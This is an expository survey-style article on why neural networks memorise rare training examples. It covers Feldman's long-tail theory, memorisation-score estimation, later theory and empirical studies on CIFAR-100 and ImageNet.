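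Influence functions have become more practical. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe versions that don't assume the network is fully trained and that approximate the Hessian efficiently enough for language models with billions of parameters. They present TracIn as an efficient alternative that needs no matrix inversion, but warn that using only selected checkpoints may make its estimates less accurate.

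## Why might a network need to memorise hard examples to generalise?

Here, an example is hard if networks rarely predict its label unless they trained on it. A network that does predict the label has therefore memorised the example. Networks often do this. Feldman points out that large datasets inevitably contain outliers and wrong labels, so a network with nearly 100% training accuracy must have fitted those too.

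The most accurate networks fit almost all their training examples, but the standard account of overfitting gives no reason why memorising the hard ones should help. On that account, a good learning method balances fit to the training data against model complexity. Common patterns justify extra complexity because they cover many examples. A single atypical or mislabelled picture doesn't, so a well-tuned method should leave it misclassified.

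Earlier theory explained part of this. Some researchers showed that training tends to find a well-behaved solution among the many that fit the data. This explains why a network that fits all its training data can still do well on new pictures, but not why it should fit all of it. Others showed that a perfect fit can be harmless, but in the problems they studied, methods without a perfect fit did just as well. Feldman makes the stronger claim that on data with a long tail, any method close to the best achievable accuracy has to memorise.

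### A mixture of common and rare subpopulations

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. The subpopulations don't have to match categories that a person would name. A few are common and many are rare, and the rare ones, called the long tail, together make up a large share of the data.

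The basic version of the model has $N$ subpopulations. Each is a single point with one correct label. The learner receives $n$ random examples and must predict the labels of new ones. It faces two kinds of uncertainty:

- **Frequencies.** Each subpopulation gets a frequency drawn at random from a list $\pi$, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. Even a learner that knows the list doesn't know which subpopulation has which frequency.
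- **Labels.** The correct labels come from a distribution $\mathcal{F}$ over possible labellings. In the case of interest, the labellings vary so much that the learner can't predict a subpopulation's label well without a sample from it.

Some subpopulations will appear in the training set exactly once, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. His main theorem gives the cost of getting them wrong:

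$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi, \mathcal{F}, A) \;\geq\; \mathrm{opt}(\pi, \mathcal{F}) + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{errn}_S(A, 1)\right]$$

$A$ is the learning algorithm and $S$ is the training set. The left side is the algorithm's expected error on new examples, averaged over the random frequencies, labels and training sets. On the right, $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve, and $\mathrm{errn}_S(A, 1)$ is the number of singletons in $S$ that the trained model misclassifies. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The remaining symbol, $\tau_1$, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set:

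$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the random frequency of one subpopulation. A subpopulation with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the formula averages the possible frequencies, weighting each by this probability.

The proof uses the fact that if a model gets a subpopulation wrong, its error on new data rises by that subpopulation's frequency. This frequency is unknown, and the labels carry no information about it because the theoretical model draws labels and frequencies independently. Each singleton that the learner gets wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the expected error.

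### The cost in numbers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training examples are singletons and that $\tau_1$ is 0.0005. A learner that misclassifies all 200 has an expected error at least $200 \times 0.0005 = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points, above the optimum. A learner that ignores the singletons' labels and guesses will get some of them right, so guessing adds 9 points of error with ten equally likely labels and 5 points with two.

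Even the best learner makes mistakes on subpopulations that are missing from the training set. In this model, their total share of the data is close to the proportion of singletons in the training set, here about 20%. With ten labels, the best possible error is therefore about 18%, and a learner that guesses on the singletons has an error of about 27%.

Feldman calculates how much a learner's error rises if it doesn't fit singletons, using a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Fitting one singleton lowers the expected error by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but there are about 8,500 of them. With ten labels, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error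 about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

So far the theorem is about fitting. To connect it to memorisation, Feldman rearranges the definition of the memorisation score:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong on } i \text{, trained with } i] = \Pr[\text{wrong on } i \text{, trained without } i] - \mathrm{mem}(A, S, i)$$

Networks trained without the picture of the hairless cat from the first section misclassify it 88% of the time. Reducing that error to 3% by training on the picture requires a memorisation score of 0.85, the difference between the two error rates.

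Limiting memorisation therefore lowers accuracy. Feldman considers an algorithm whose memorisation scores can't exceed 0.5, on a problem with ten labels and a Zipf distribution over 5,000 subpopulations. The limit reduces accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 training examples and 1.5 points with 50,000. Differential privacy also rules out high memorisation scores, because it guarantees that no single training example changes the result much. Feldman cites experiments in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy. He expects better techniques to close only part of that gap.

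### Why the learner must fit useless outliers too

$\tau_1$ averages over singletons, some of which are much more useful to memorise than others. Some come from what Feldman calls atypical subpopulations, with frequencies around $1/n$. Memorising one of these helps because more examples from its subpopulation will turn up. Others are outliers from subpopulations so rare that the learner will probably never see another member. An ideal learner would memorise only the atypical examples, but it can't distinguish them from outliers when it has seen each only once.

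One of Feldman's examples uses only two frequencies, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, with half of the data in each group. For 1,000 training examples, the expected numbers are roughly:

| | Frequency of each | Subpopulations | Singletons in the training set | Share of new data they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Outliers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

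A learner given the frequencies could ignore the 500 outliers and lose at most 0.05 points of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it can't distinguish the outliers from the other 184 singletons. Ignoring all 684 could lower accuracy by more than 18 points, while fitting them all does no harm, since every label in this version of the model is correct. The best strategy is therefore to memorise all 684, even though only 184 are useful, so both groups have high memorisation scores even when the learner is optimal.

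This is also why the standard theory leads to the wrong choice about how much to memorise. Its guarantees must hold for any set of frequencies, including one where every singleton is an outlier and memorising singletons gains nothing. Someone who relied on such a guarantee would therefore fit no singletons.

### Which assumptions do the work?

The learner can't tell outliers from atypical examples partly because the theoretical model treats examples as points without features. Real pictures contain clues that help separate the two. For example, a frame of camera static looks like junk, whereas a hairless cat looks like an animal that might appear again. A learner that can use such clues doesn't need to memorise every outlier, so the argument is strongest for rare examples that look equally plausible.

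The theorem also compares each algorithm with the best possible one, which can store any label without disturbing its other predictions. A real network uses the same parameters for every image and may not be able to do this, so experiments are needed to find out whether memorising one example helps or harms predictions on others.

Many rare examples do not by themselves make memorisation necessary. Suppose that half of the data comes from 25 subpopulations with a frequency of 2% each, and the other half from a million subpopulations with a frequency of 0.00005% each. A training set of 1,000 will contain about 500 singletons, nearly all of them outliers. Getting every one wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.025 percentage points. Feldman proves more generally that if no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, not fitting singletons has a negligible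 effect on accuracy.

Memorisation can be necessary even when the distribution has no long tail in the usual sense. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) considers $n$ examples from $n$ equally common subpopulations. About 37% of the examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulations, and all of them are worth fitting. The need to memorise depends on how much of the data lies in subpopulations with frequencies around $1/n$, and therefore on the size of the training set. If there are 1,000 equally common subpopulations, 1,000 examples will include about 368 singletons, but 10,000 examples will usually include none. With a long tail, the problem persists because a larger training set includes new subpopulations that were too rare to appear before.

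An experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits this pattern. An image classifier trained with a penalty that stopped memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training pictures, while its performance on larger classes sometimes improved.

To account for wrong labels, Feldman multiplies the extra error from each unfitted singleton by a margin, which is the probability that its given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose there are ten possible labels and a random label replaces the original in 20% of cases. The given label is then correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.8, and the 10 points that could be lost in the earlier example become 8. If random labels replace 80% of the originals, the margin is 0.2 and only 2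 points could be lost. Fitting singletons is still the best strategy, because the given label remains the most likely one.

That changes when the errors are systematic. If the people labelling the data usually mistake hairless cats for dogs, and the learner has reason to expect this, "cat" is the better prediction and memorising "dog" does harm. The argument also doesn't cover mislabelled examples from common subpopulations. If someone labels an ordinary tabby "chair", the learner can infer the right label from the other tabbies, so memorising "chair" is unnecessary and possibly harmful. Networks memorise such labels anyway, and Feldman's explanation is that standard datasets have few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples, so researchers have tuned their methods to memorise aggressively. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise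 concludes that this tendency helps when the noise rate is low but may hurt when it is high.

**Similar predictions within a subpopulation.** In the basic model, a new example can be identical to a training example. This almost never happens with photographs, so a network's prediction on a training photograph has no direct effect on its accuracy on new ones. In principle, someone could alter a network to misclassify every photograph it trained on without changing its test accuracy.

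Feldman therefore adds an assumption, called coupling, that an algorithm's predictions on a training example resemble its predictions on new examples from the same subpopulation. The strength of coupling for singletons, $\lambda_1$, runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the extra error from not fitting them. With $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, the 10 points become 6. Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, have strong coupling if the subpopulations form tight, separate clusters. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when there are many more dimensions than examples and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. For deep networks, he argues only that strong coupling is likely, because their last layers behave somewhat like both of these methods.

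Coupling links self-influence to cross-influence in this theory. Memorising a singleton improves generalisation only if the example also has positive cross-influence on new members of its subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang tested this prediction by looking for memorised training images whose removal makes networks fail on similar test images.

### Later theory on whether memorisation is necessary

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, but Brown and colleagues show that accurate learning can require a model to store almost everything about an example, including details irrelevant to the task. In one of their problems, an example is a string of $d$ bits. Each subpopulation has fixed values at a few positions and random values everywhere else, and the learner must identify which subpopulation a new string belongs to. With only one string from a subpopulation, the learner can't identify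 the fixed positions. It has to compare new strings with the entire old one, so the model must retain information about the random bits too.

They prove that, for such problems, any algorithm close to the optimum must store a constant fraction of the bits in the training set. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind. Attacks that used only the classifiers' outputs recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits in the singletons. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which the team calls a significant simplification for language or images, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it.

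These results apply to subpopulations with a single example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) study subpopulations with a few more. They measure memorisation as the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the distribution they came from. When the points in each subpopulation follow a normal distribution, the memorisation required is inversely proportional to the number of examples. For the bit strings of Brown and colleagues, it falls exponentially. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from one example to five divides the requirement by 5 in the first problem and by 256 in the second.

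In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with new examples from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that in a linear model memorisation can also help with new combinations of rare features. Each example combines several features, some of them very rare. A model that fits all its training data can learn the effect of a feature it saw only once, and then make good predictions for combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training. If a new example combines $t$ such features and the training labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is at most about $\sigma^2 t$. The result doesn't show that memorisation is necessary.

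Memorisation can be necessary even without rare subpopulations. According to Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, *Memorize to Generalize* (2022) shows that linear regression can also force a learner to memorise labels. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, go further by studying problems without labels, in which the loss is a convex function of the parameters and so has no misleading local minima. They count an example as memorised if someone inspecting the trained model can tell with high confidence that the example was in the training set.

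In one of their problems, the learner must estimate the direction of a distribution's average from a sample of points in a high-dimensional space. An error of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For any algorithm that needs no more data than this, there is a distribution for which an observer can identify a constant fraction of the training examples, again on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The learner's only information about the average comes from its training points, so an accurate answer must align more closely with them than with new points. This can happen even when no point is rarer or harder than the others.

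This differs from the memorisation that Feldman's score measures. An observer might recognise a training picture because the network is slightly more confident about it, even if the network would have predicted the correct label without training on it. The result supports the general idea that accurate models must reveal their training data, but doesn't explain why hard examples in particular have high memorisation scores.

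Voitovych and colleagues extend this work and find an error threshold for some families of convex problems. Differentially private algorithms can reach this threshold without making any training example identifiable. To get clearly below it, any algorithm that uses data efficiently must make a constant fraction of its training examples identifiable.

They also show that classification can avoid this trade-off if the set of possible rules is simple enough. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, the set of rules that output "yes" above some cut-off and "no" below it has a VC dimension of 1. When the VC dimension is small compared with the size of the training set, there are accurate learners for which an observer can identify only a small fraction of the training examples.

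Feldman's argument has a similar limit, since it applies only when the learner can't predict some labels from the rest of the data. He says this can happen when the true labelling is too complex for $n$ examples to determine, or when a simple rule exists but the learner lacks the computing power to find it. In the second case, that learner must memorise rare examples, but a better learner could predict their labels.

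## Which examples did Feldman and Zhang find to be memorised?

Feldman's theorem implies that accurate networks memorise rare examples, but nobody can check it directly, because the subpopulations in a real dataset and their frequencies are unknown. Feldman and Zhang therefore estimated the memorisation score of every training example in MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. In ImageNet and CIFAR-100, about a third of the examples had substantial scores. The examples with the highest scores were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

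### Leaving out one example at a time

Scoring every CIFAR-100 example directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang base that figure on a rough rule of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per example, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate. A closer calculation gives fewer runs, because the share of networks that predict the label over $r$ runs has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{r}$. For a standard deviation of 0.1, 25 runs per example are enough, which is still 1.25 million runs for 50,000 examples. Training one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 took about four hours on a single graphics processor, so all the runs would take about 570 years on that processor.

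### Leaving out 30% at a time

The subsampling estimator leaves out many examples in each run, so that one network serves as a test for all of them. For a dataset of $n$ examples, it works as follows:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets $I_1, \dots, I_t$ of the training set, each with $m$ examples.
2. Train a network $h_k$ on each subset $I_k$.
3. For each example $i$, find the share of networks that predict its label correctly, separately for the networks that trained on it and those that didn't.
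4. Subtract the second share from the first.

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}_m(i) = \Pr_k\left[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k\right] - \Pr_k\left[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k\right]$$

The networks in the two groups also differ in which other examples they trained on, but these differences are random and average out, leaving the effect of example $i$. The result estimates the average leave-one-out score of $i$ over random training sets of size $m$. Checking the same networks' predictions on test pictures instead of on example $i$ gives cross-influences. The full ImageNet influence matrix would take more than 250 gigabytes, so Feldman and Zhang released only the parts in which both pictures belong to the same category.

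Feldman and Zhang set $m$ to 70% of the dataset and trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet they trained 2,000, because each run needed far more computation. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on any given example and 1,200 don't. If 2,716 of the 2,800 networks trained on the hairless cat classify it correctly, and 144 of the other 1,200 do, its memorisation score is $0.97 - 0.12 = 0.85$.

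Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the expected squared error of each estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{error})^2\right] \leq \frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

The first two terms arise because each group has a limited number of networks. The last covers the unlikely case that one group is very small. With $p = 0.3$, the typical error is at most 0.035 for 4,000 networks and 0.049 for 2,000. The actual error is usually smaller. For an example that networks always predict correctly after training on it, and half the time without training on it, the standard deviation is about 0.014 with 4,000 networks. The bound depends on the size of the dataset only through the ratio $m/n$, so scoring 1.28 million ImageNet pictures takes no more runs than scoring 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures.

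The bound applies to scores for 70% subsets, which can differ from scores for the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on 70% of the data had a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with about 76% for networks trained on all of it. Networks trained on less data are worse at predicting examples they haven't seen, so the estimated scores should be somewhat too high.

The two methods score duplicates differently. Leave-one-out retraining gives each of two identical hairless cats a score near zero. But a random 70% subset that omits one copy also omits the other about 30% of the time, so the subsampling estimator gives each a score of about $0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.26$. With three copies, the score falls to about 0.08. Larger subsets would reduce the difference between the methods, but they would leave fewer networks that hadn't trained on a given example.

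*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) compared the estimates with leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 examples and found a close match. The comparison used correlations, which wouldn't show whether all the estimates were slightly too high, and a random sample of 150 probably includes few duplicates.

### Low, middling and high scores

In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples, or 36%, scored above 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples, or roughly 410,000 pictures, scored 0.3 or higher. Memorisation was much rarer in MNIST, which Feldman and Zhang included for comparison because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

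The CIFAR-100 result is consistent with Feldman's proof that the average score equals the generalisation gap. If networks with a test accuracy of 72.3% fit nearly all their training pictures, the average score should be about 0.27. But few examples score close to the average. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues estimated scores for many networks in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (2023) and found, as Feldman and Zhang had, that most examples score near 0 or near 1.

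Feldman and Zhang looked at pictures with scores around 0, 0.5 and 1 in categories such as "bobsled" and "bee". Many of those near 0 were clearly typical, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A score near 0.5 usually means that about half of the networks predict the label without training on the picture. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this range with chairs. An ordinary chair resembles many others in the dataset, a rocking chair resembles a few, and the Iron Throne resembles almost none. The paper also ranks real pictures by how well networks predict them without training on them. In many ImageNet categories, the easiest pictures were centred close-ups, while in the hardest the object was barely visible or the viewer had to guess it from the context. The hardest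 CIFAR pictures included a burning forest and a bottle lying on its side.

In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) created artificial images with high memorisation scores by computing the pseudoinverse (a generalisation of the matrix inverse) of an image.

Zhou and colleagues adapted the estimator for a task in which a network adds up the digits in a picture and the digit 9 is rare. They trained 100 networks on random 80% subsets and measured the effect on the loss. Pictures containing a 9 scored 2.41 on average, so training on them generally reduced their own loss. The standard deviation was 7.54 and the maximum 80.38, so a few pictures contributed much of the average. The test covered only pictures containing a 9, so it can't show whether they score higher than pictures with common digits.

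### Agreement between architectures

A memorisation score depends on both the example and the training procedure, so another kind of network could memorise different pictures. Feldman and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-100 by training 2,000 networks for each of four architectures: ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. They compared which examples scored above various cut-offs, and how much the scores differed. Two independent sets of ResNet-50 networks agreed closely, so chance had little effect on the scores. The other architectures also agreed well with ResNet-50, though less so when their accuracy was further from ResNet-50's.

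Jiang and colleagues found similar agreement on CIFAR-10. They ranked examples by how often networks predict them correctly without having trained on them, and the rankings from Inception and three other architectures had correlations above 0.91. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* recomputed the CIFAR-100 scores in 2026 with a different architecture, WideResNet-16-4, and again reported two peaks. All these networks are convolutional, meaning they scan a picture with small filters, so the results may not carry over to newer designs such as vision transformers.

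### Are harder examples memorised more?

The answer depends on how we measure difficulty. Jiang and colleagues use the consistency score, which is how often networks predict an example's label correctly without training on it. They measured it for subsets ranging from 10% to 90% of the data, with 2,000 networks for each size, and averaged the results. At a single subset size of 70%, the consistency score is exactly the second term in Feldman and Zhang's estimator. If $F_i$ is the share of networks that classify example $i$ correctly after training on it, and $C_i$ is its consistency score at that size, then

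$$\mathrm{mem}_i = F_i - C_i$$

When networks fit their whole training set, $F_i$ is close to 1 and the memorisation score is about $1 - C_i$. Feldman and Zhang point this out themselves. The table shows the relationship for the pictures from the first section and one more, again with invented numbers:

| Picture | Correct after training on it | Correct without it (consistency) | 1 − consistency | Memorisation score |
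|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Cat seen from behind | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Hairless cat | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Blurred picture | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

In the first four rows, harder pictures have higher memorisation scores almost entirely because of how the score is defined. If every $F_i$ were 1, the correlation between the two scores would be exactly −1 on any dataset where the scores vary, so presenting a strong correlation between them as a discovery about how networks learn would be a mistake.

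The blurred picture is the exception, because most networks misclassify it even after training on it. Since $F_i$ can't exceed 1, the memorisation score can't exceed $1 - C_i$, so an example with a consistency score of 0.7 can't have a memorisation score above 0.3. A hard example's memorisation score can be anywhere between about 0 and $1 - C_i$, depending on how often networks fit it. Highly memorised examples are therefore hard by definition, but only experiments can show whether the converse is true.

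Studies that look for memorisation only among hard examples can miss most of it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of why image classifiers fail on scientific data, measured memorisation on only the hardest 5% of training examples, on the grounds that these were the most likely to be memorised. If a network can't fit those examples, they will have low memorisation scores even if it memorised many others. In CIFAR-100, where 36% of examples scored above 0.25, a 5% sample would miss most of the memorised examples.

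*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that Feldman's score measures generalisation instead of memorisation, because it depends on whether the other examples predict the label. It proposes an alternative measure in which each training picture gets an additional random label. An extra layer learns to predict that label from the network's internal representation of the picture, without affecting the rest of the network. Because the random label is unrelated to the picture's content, the layer can succeed only if the representation keeps details that distinguish that picture from others. On CIFAR-100, repeated estimates of this measure correlated at about 0.9 with each other but only 0.08 with Feldman's score.

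Both measures could be sound despite the near-zero correlation. A network could store enough detail to recognise one particular tabby without needing that detail to predict "cat". The tabby would then have a low memorisation score and a high random-label accuracy. A network may therefore have stored details specific to a picture even when the picture's memorisation score is low.

### Difficulty measured in other ways

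A link between an example's difficulty and its memorisation is a real finding if the measure of difficulty doesn't use networks trained without that example. Jiang and colleagues measured how quickly networks learn each training example by averaging the probability of its correct label from the start of training. For CIFAR-10, this average had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. The result wasn't guaranteed, because learning speed is measured on examples in the training set and consistency on examples held out of it.

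Their explanation is that similar examples have similar gradients, so each training step on one also helps the model fit the others, as with the three copies in the earlier four-example model.

Jiang and colleagues also tried several measures of difficulty based on how close an example's pixels are to those of other pictures, but these had almost no relationship with consistency. The best of them reached a rank correlation of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-100. Distances between the network's internal representations predicted consistency better, but not as well as learning speed did.

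*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* compared learning speed with the memorisation score. For each example, it recorded the training step from which the network classified that example correctly for the rest of training. This step had a correlation of 0.81 with Feldman and Zhang's estimator, so examples that networks learn late tend to be memorised.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes cumulative sample loss as a low-compute substitute for the memorisation score. Cumulative sample loss is the average loss on an example over all passes through the training data. It is close to Jiang and colleagues' measure, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they averaged. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) measures how sharply the loss curves around each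 picture. The pictures with the highest curvature were rare or mislabelled.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts how often a network goes from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it. Some examples are forgotten many times and others never, and different architectures tend to forget the same examples. Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting tracks consistency slightly less well than the probability average does. It also takes longer to become informative, because a network can't forget a hard example before it has learned it.

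In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measure prediction depth, which is how many layers a network needs to settle on a prediction. After each layer, they classify a picture by a vote among the 30 training pictures with the closest internal representations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always matches the network's final answer. They trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on random 90% subsets of CIFAR-100. Networks that hadn't trained on a picture nearly always agreed on its class if its prediction depth was low.

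But networks can agree on an answer that doesn't match the given label. If someone labels a picture of an ordinary tabby "chair", networks that didn't train on it will probably all predict "cat", and settle on that answer in an early layer. This low prediction depth suggests the picture is easy, but its consistency score is near 0 and its memorisation score is near 1. Prediction depth can detect such a picture if the network has trained on it. Among the training pictures that Baldock and colleagues show, those whose predictions settled only at the last layer were mislabelled or visually confusing.

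### Do larger networks memorise more?

Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, using 400 random 70% subsets for each size. The table gives the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-100 when trained on the full training set. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
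| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

ResNet-8 misclassifies a third of its training pictures, so many hard pictures, like the blurred one above, have low memorisation scores. As networks grow, they first fit more of these pictures, which raises the average score. Once they fit every training picture, they can only improve on pictures they haven't trained on, which lowers the average. The average score peaked at ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. The gap in the table peaks later, probably because a 70% subset is easier to fit than the full dataset. On ImageNet, even the largest networks in the study didn't fit all their training data, and the average score kept rising with size.

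The average hides opposite changes in individual examples. Larger networks had more examples with scores near 0 and also more with scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 examples by how their scores changed with size, treating changes below a set tolerance as no change:

| Pattern as networks grow | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
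| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that memorisation decreases for most examples. Even if we include examples whose scores rise and then fall, the total is 46% with the smaller tolerance and 29% with the larger one. The percentages are also sensitive to noise. With 400 subsets, only about 120 networks leave out a given example, so a score's standard deviation can reach about 0.05, which is as large as the smaller tolerance.

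As networks get larger, scores tend to fall for hard pictures with correct labels, because larger networks are better at recognising them without training on them. For one picture labelled "plain", ResNet-20 gave the correct label a probability of 0.22 and "caterpillar" a higher one, while ResNet-110 gave the correct label 0.86. Scores tend to rise for ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, because larger networks give a higher probability to another reasonable label. For one picture labelled "willow tree", ResNet-20 gave that label a probability of 0.74, but ResNet-110 gave it only 0.20 and gave "forest" 0.75. The larger network must therefore rely more on having trained on that picture to give the label in the dataset.

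Lukasik and colleagues also use a toy problem to show how a larger network can memorise less. A few outliers from one class lie close together inside a circle of points from the other class. A smaller network learned separate regions around the outliers, so it misclassified one that was missing from its training set. A larger network learned a single region around them all, so it could predict the missing outlier's class from the others.

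Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the output of a larger one, reduced memorisation and usually raised test accuracy. ResNet-32's test accuracy was 69% with ordinary training and 73% when it learned from ResNet-110, although its training accuracy fell from 98% to 95%. About 97% of the examples that distillation made less memorised were ones that larger networks memorise more than smaller ones do, and these are often ambiguous or mislabelled. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that not memorising these examples lets the small network do better on others. This fits the earlier theory, in which memorising a wrong label doesn't help when the other examples are already enough to learn the right one.

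The average probability of the correct label and prediction depth are measures of difficulty that take less compute than the memorisation score. Both correlate well with consistency, but neither had the memorisation score's two peaks. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to rank examples. More seriously, prediction depth also failed to separate the examples whose memorisation changed most from those whose memorisation changed least. Lukasik and colleagues describe TracIn as a related way to find examples that are difficult to learn, so a good correlation with the memorisation score wouldn't show that TracIn captures how memorisation changes between networks.

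## Does memorising one example help on others?

Feldman's theory predicts that memorising a rare training picture improves accuracy on new pictures from the same subpopulation. Some training pictures with high self-influence should therefore also have high cross-influence on a few test pictures. Feldman and Zhang found support for the theory both when they removed memorised pictures as a group and when they searched for individual training pictures that help individual test pictures. However, in later work, one removal test had the opposite result, and in some cases memorising an example stopped the network from learning something more general.

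### Removing memorised pictures

Feldman and Zhang removed every training picture with a memorisation score above a threshold, retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. Accuracy usually falls when there is less training data, so they also retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen pictures. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 removes about 32% of the training set. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points without the memorised pictures and by about 2.6 points without the random ones. The difference of about 0.8 points is about 400 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures.

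Feldman and Zhang think this is because most randomly chosen pictures are easy, and the network can do without them. The memorised group also includes mislabelled pictures, which may contribute nothing or do harm, so the correctly labelled ones could be more useful than the group's average.

However, removing a picture takes away everything the network learned from it, including features that have little to do with memorising its label. The removal test therefore shows that memorised pictures are useful as a group, but not that they help in the way the theory describes.

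### Pairs of training and test pictures

If the theory is right, a memorised picture should help a lot with a few similar test pictures and make little difference to the rest. To find such cases, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training picture and a test picture that met three conditions:

- The training picture has a memorisation score of at least 0.25.
- Its influence on the test picture is at least 0.15, or 15 percentage points of accuracy on that picture.
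- Both pictures have the same label, because the theory only explains benefits within a subpopulation.

CIFAR-100 has 5 million pairs with matching labels and ImageNet has about 64 million, so a search this large could turn up many false matches. As a check, the CIFAR-100 search was run twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The two runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. With 2,000 networks, chance gives an influence estimate a standard deviation of at most about 0.024, so a pair with no real influence would almost never reach the 0.15 threshold. The pairs found in only one run probably have a true influence close to that threshold.

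The main searches gave these results:

| Dataset | Pairs | Different test pictures | Share of the test set | Test pictures with only one such training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In each dataset, at least 87% of the affected test pictures had only one training picture that helped them this much. This matters because Feldman's argument is about singletons, which a learner can't tell apart from useless outliers. On CIFAR-100, other architectures produced similar sets of pairs.

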